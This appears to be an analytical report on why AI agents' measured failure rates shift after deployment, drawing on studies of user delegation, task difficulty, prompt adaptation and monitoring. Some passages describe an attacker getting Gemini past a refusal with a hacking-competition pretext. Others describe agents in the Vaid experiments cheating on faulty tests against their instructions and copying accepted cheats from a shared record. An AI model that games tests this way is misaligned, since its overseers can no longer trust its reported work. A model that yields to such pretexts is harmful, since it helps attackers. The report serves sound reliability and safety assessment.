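The best public data on how users delegate come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong.

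Running more sessions without approvals can raise the rate of harmful actions even if the agent proposes them no more often. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 0.1% of sessions, and users who approve each action catch 80% of the harmful ones. If all the others are carried out, increasing the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40% raises the rate of harmful actions from 0.036% to 0.052% of sessions. Users could prevent some of these by interrupting the agent, but only if they notice in time.

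The comparison doesn't show how much any individual user changed. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted the agent to work more independently from the start. Some of the difference may also come from users changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

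Anthropic also found that the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. New users, the season and growing trust may therefore all have affected the same measure within five months.

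### Harder tasks

Harder tasks should raise the overall failure rate, since Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For tasks of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

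These figures describe whoever was active each month, and the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. New users with bigger projects could explain much of the increase. The measure also rises when people send more requests. If one request in 1,000 is that long, about 2% of people who send 20 requests will send at least one, compared with about 26% of people who send 300. The growth in the share of users is therefore a poor guide to the growth in the share of tasks, which the failure-rate formula uses.

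Melas-Kyriazi comes closer to measuring that share in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a study of developers using the coding tool Cursor at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Two much stronger models were released during that period. Messages about low-complexity work increased by 22% and those about high-complexity work by 68%. If the easy and hard tasks in the invented example grew at these rates, hard tasks would go from 10% to about 13% of the mix. The new agent's failure rate would be 1.1%, above the 0.95% forecast but well below the old agent's 1.9%. Judging by the Cursor data, the jump to 40% is much larger than a typical product would see over eight months.

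In the Cursor data, developers first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty and moved to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against the second and third weeks after release. If ChatGPT users take as long to adjust as those developers did, the check ended before most of the shift to harder tasks.

Studying a fixed group of companies keeps new companies from distorting the result, but individual developers could still join or leave. Melas-Kyriazi doesn't say whether the study followed the same people. Cursor supplied the data and benefits from the conclusion that better models create more demand.

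### Prompts and task mixes

One experiment separates the effect of a better model from that of users adapting their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to write prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a target picture. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts. Each person made at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

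People randomly assigned to DALL-E 3 produced closer copies of a target image than people assigned to DALL-E 2. The random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much to begin with. Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which gave 51% of the improvement, so the other 49% came from people writing prompts that suited the new model. Automatically rewriting people's prompts cancelled 58% of the gain from the new model, apparently because the rewritten prompts didn't always match what people wanted.

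Replaying old prompts would have predicted only about half the improvement in this experiment, whereas it predicts too much in the invented example. Jahani and colleagues fixed the task, so their participants could adapt only by writing better prompts, while real users can also choose harder work. The experiment dates from December 2023 and measured the similarity of images, so the 49% may not apply to agents. A developer could still use the same method by replaying old requests through a new agent and comparing the results with those of randomly chosen users who wrote their own.

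Reports on ordinary use provide weaker evidence that users change what they do in response to an agent's failures. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations with the Claude chatbot, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes these changes partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. Some coding work also moved from the chatbot to other Claude products. Each of these shifts can change a failure rate, but none is necessarily a response to how often Claude fails.

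In the same data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points within the same narrowly defined task and about four after further controls for model, type of use and country. Experience may have taught these users to write better prompts. But early adopters may always have been more skilled, and people who had poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample.

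| Study | What it compares | Can it separate adaptation from a change of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Jahani and colleagues | Randomly assigned users, with old prompts replayed | Yes, for one kind of image task |
| Melas-Kyriazi | Developers at 500 companies over time | Partly, since individual developers may change |
| Anthropic, on success | Longer-term and newer users doing the same task | No, because the two groups may always have differed |
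| Anthropic, on autonomy | Users with different numbers of sessions | No, for the same reason |
| Johnston and colleagues | Everyone active in each month | No |

### Attackers who come back

When an agent handles some class of request badly, users send fewer requests of that kind and attackers send more. Because users avoid these requests, the overall failure rate can hide the weakness while attackers are learning to exploit it.

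In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker had asked Gemini for help exploiting a compromised system. Gemini declined, but it gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be working on a hacking competition. The attacker used the same pretext in later requests. A list of requests collected before the attacker discovered that this pretext worked would have given it too little weight.

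Attackers can also respond to a new safeguard by making more attempts or by leaving. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance that each attempt succeeds in the earlier example, where attackers succeeded once per million demands. If attackers make twice as many attempts, successes stay at about one per million. If half of the attackers switch to another company's agent, successes fall to 0.25 per million. The agent is equally resistant in both cases, and the attackers who left could return as soon as somebody shares a method that works.

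Sharing makes such a return more likely because attacks that break one model often break others, as the 2026 competition showed. Company threat reports show only part of this process, because they cover only the accounts a company has identified, and the company usually can't tell whether a banned attacker has stopped, opened a new account or moved to a competitor.

### Agents that learn from other agents

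An agent's inputs can change much faster when they come from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

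Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agents read.

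Under the failure-rate formula, such a team's cheating rate would depend heavily on the share of agents that see an accepted cheat. About 5% of all agents cheat if 1% see one, and about 22% cheat if 20% do. That share is also hard to keep low, because the next agents read each accepted cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. If they did so independently, a member of a four-agent team would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one teammate's cheat in the second round, and the cheating rate would rise to about 67%. A test that stopped after the first round would measure only about half that rate.

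Vaid traced the high first-round rate to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

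In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and didn't randomly assign which other neighbours would cheat. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The gap shrank when a new agent took over with only written notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

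These percentages aren't failure rates for real teams, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, an assessor would miss this kind of failure by testing each agent alone or by replaying old sessions in which no agent had cheated.

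### Staged release

A developer can measure strategic response by giving a new agent to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups experience the same holidays and news, so a lasting difference between their tasks is a response to the agent. If the developer also replays each group's tasks through both agents, the results fill all four cells of the table in the invented example. In that example, they would show that the new agent fails half as often as the old one on either mix of tasks, even though the failure rate in use has risen.

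This works only if the developer chooses the users at random. Volunteers for early access are likely to be more skilled and more ambitious than other users. The test must also last long enough for people to adjust, which means more than six weeks, based on the Cursor evidence. If agents or colleagues share files, the developer should assign whole teams to one version, because otherwise one group's work becomes input for the other.

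A small release is less useful for measuring rare failures and attacks. By the rule given earlier, the developer needs about 300,000 independent demands without a failure to put a 95% upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. Attackers may not bother with an agent that few people use, so a first month with few attacks doesn't show what will happen after full release.

### Monitoring shares and failures separately

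If the overall failure rate rises from 0.95% to 2.3%, the developer needs to know whether users have brought harder tasks or the agent has become worse. The developer can tell by monitoring each class's share and failure rate separately.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, designed a system for self-driving cars. All the cars report the situations they meet, and the manufacturer updates the share of each class of situation and recalculates the risk. If the risk exceeds a limit, the manufacturer runs more tests. The researchers estimate the failure probability for a class that has passed t tests without a failure as 1 ÷ (t + 2).

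Suppose an agent has passed 998 tests on easy tasks and 98 on hard ones, giving estimated failure probabilities of 0.1% and 1%. If 10% of tasks are hard, the overall estimate is 0.19%, ignoring the severity of accidents. If the hard share rises to 40%, the estimate becomes 0.46%, and it would take 208 more hard tests without a failure to bring it back to 0.19%. These are average estimates, so an upper confidence bound would be higher.

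Haensel and colleagues add new observations to all the old ones, so their estimated shares respond slowly to change. If a million old records contain 10% hard tasks and 100,000 new ones contain 40%, the combined share is only 12.7%. An agent developer who wants to notice a change in users' behaviour should compare recent records with older ones instead of pooling them.

Monitoring by class also fails when users become selective about which tasks within a class they delegate. Suppose the agent fails 18% of the time on half of the hard tasks and 2% of the time on the other half, for an average of 10%. If users stop delegating the first half, the failure rate for hard tasks falls to 2% even though the agent hasn't improved. The developer could detect this by regularly rerunning a fixed set of tasks, because the agent's results on that set would stay the same.

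### Expiry dates and triggers

Zhao proposes that every reliability claim should state how long it is valid and how much change it allows. The input distribution would have a date, a list of known gaps, and triggers for updating it. Between full assessments, the developer would use lighter monitoring. Zhao also distinguishes changes in the service, in its use, and in the judging procedure, since each can invalidate a different part of the assessment.

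For a common class of tasks, a developer can calculate in advance what share should trigger a response. If the new agent in the example fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and its overall failure rate must stay below 1.5%, hard tasks must make up less than (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ (5 − 0.5), or about 22%, of its tasks.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks exceed 22% of use | Users delegate more, or new users have arrived | Recalculate the failure rate and test hard tasks further |
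| More failures on the fixed set of tasks | The agent or its tools have changed | Repeat the tests in every class |
| More failures in a class, but not on the fixed set | Tasks within the class have changed | Collect new examples and redefine the class |
| A new attack method succeeds | Attackers have found or shared a weakness | Try the method in every scenario, without waiting for it to become common |
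| An accepted cheat appears in a shared record | Other agents may copy it | Remove the record and check the work of the agents that read it |

An expiry date is most useful for gradual changes that no single trigger would catch. The Cursor data suggest making a new estimate about two months after a major release, when users have had time to take on harder work. Failure rates also vary within OpenAI's deployments, which is another reason to set expiry periods in months rather than years. Seasonal changes are easier to plan for, and Anthropic's June 2026 report helps because Anthropic now samples often enough to show use by the hour. No fixed period is short enough for attacks, since one person can publish a working method the day after an assessment.
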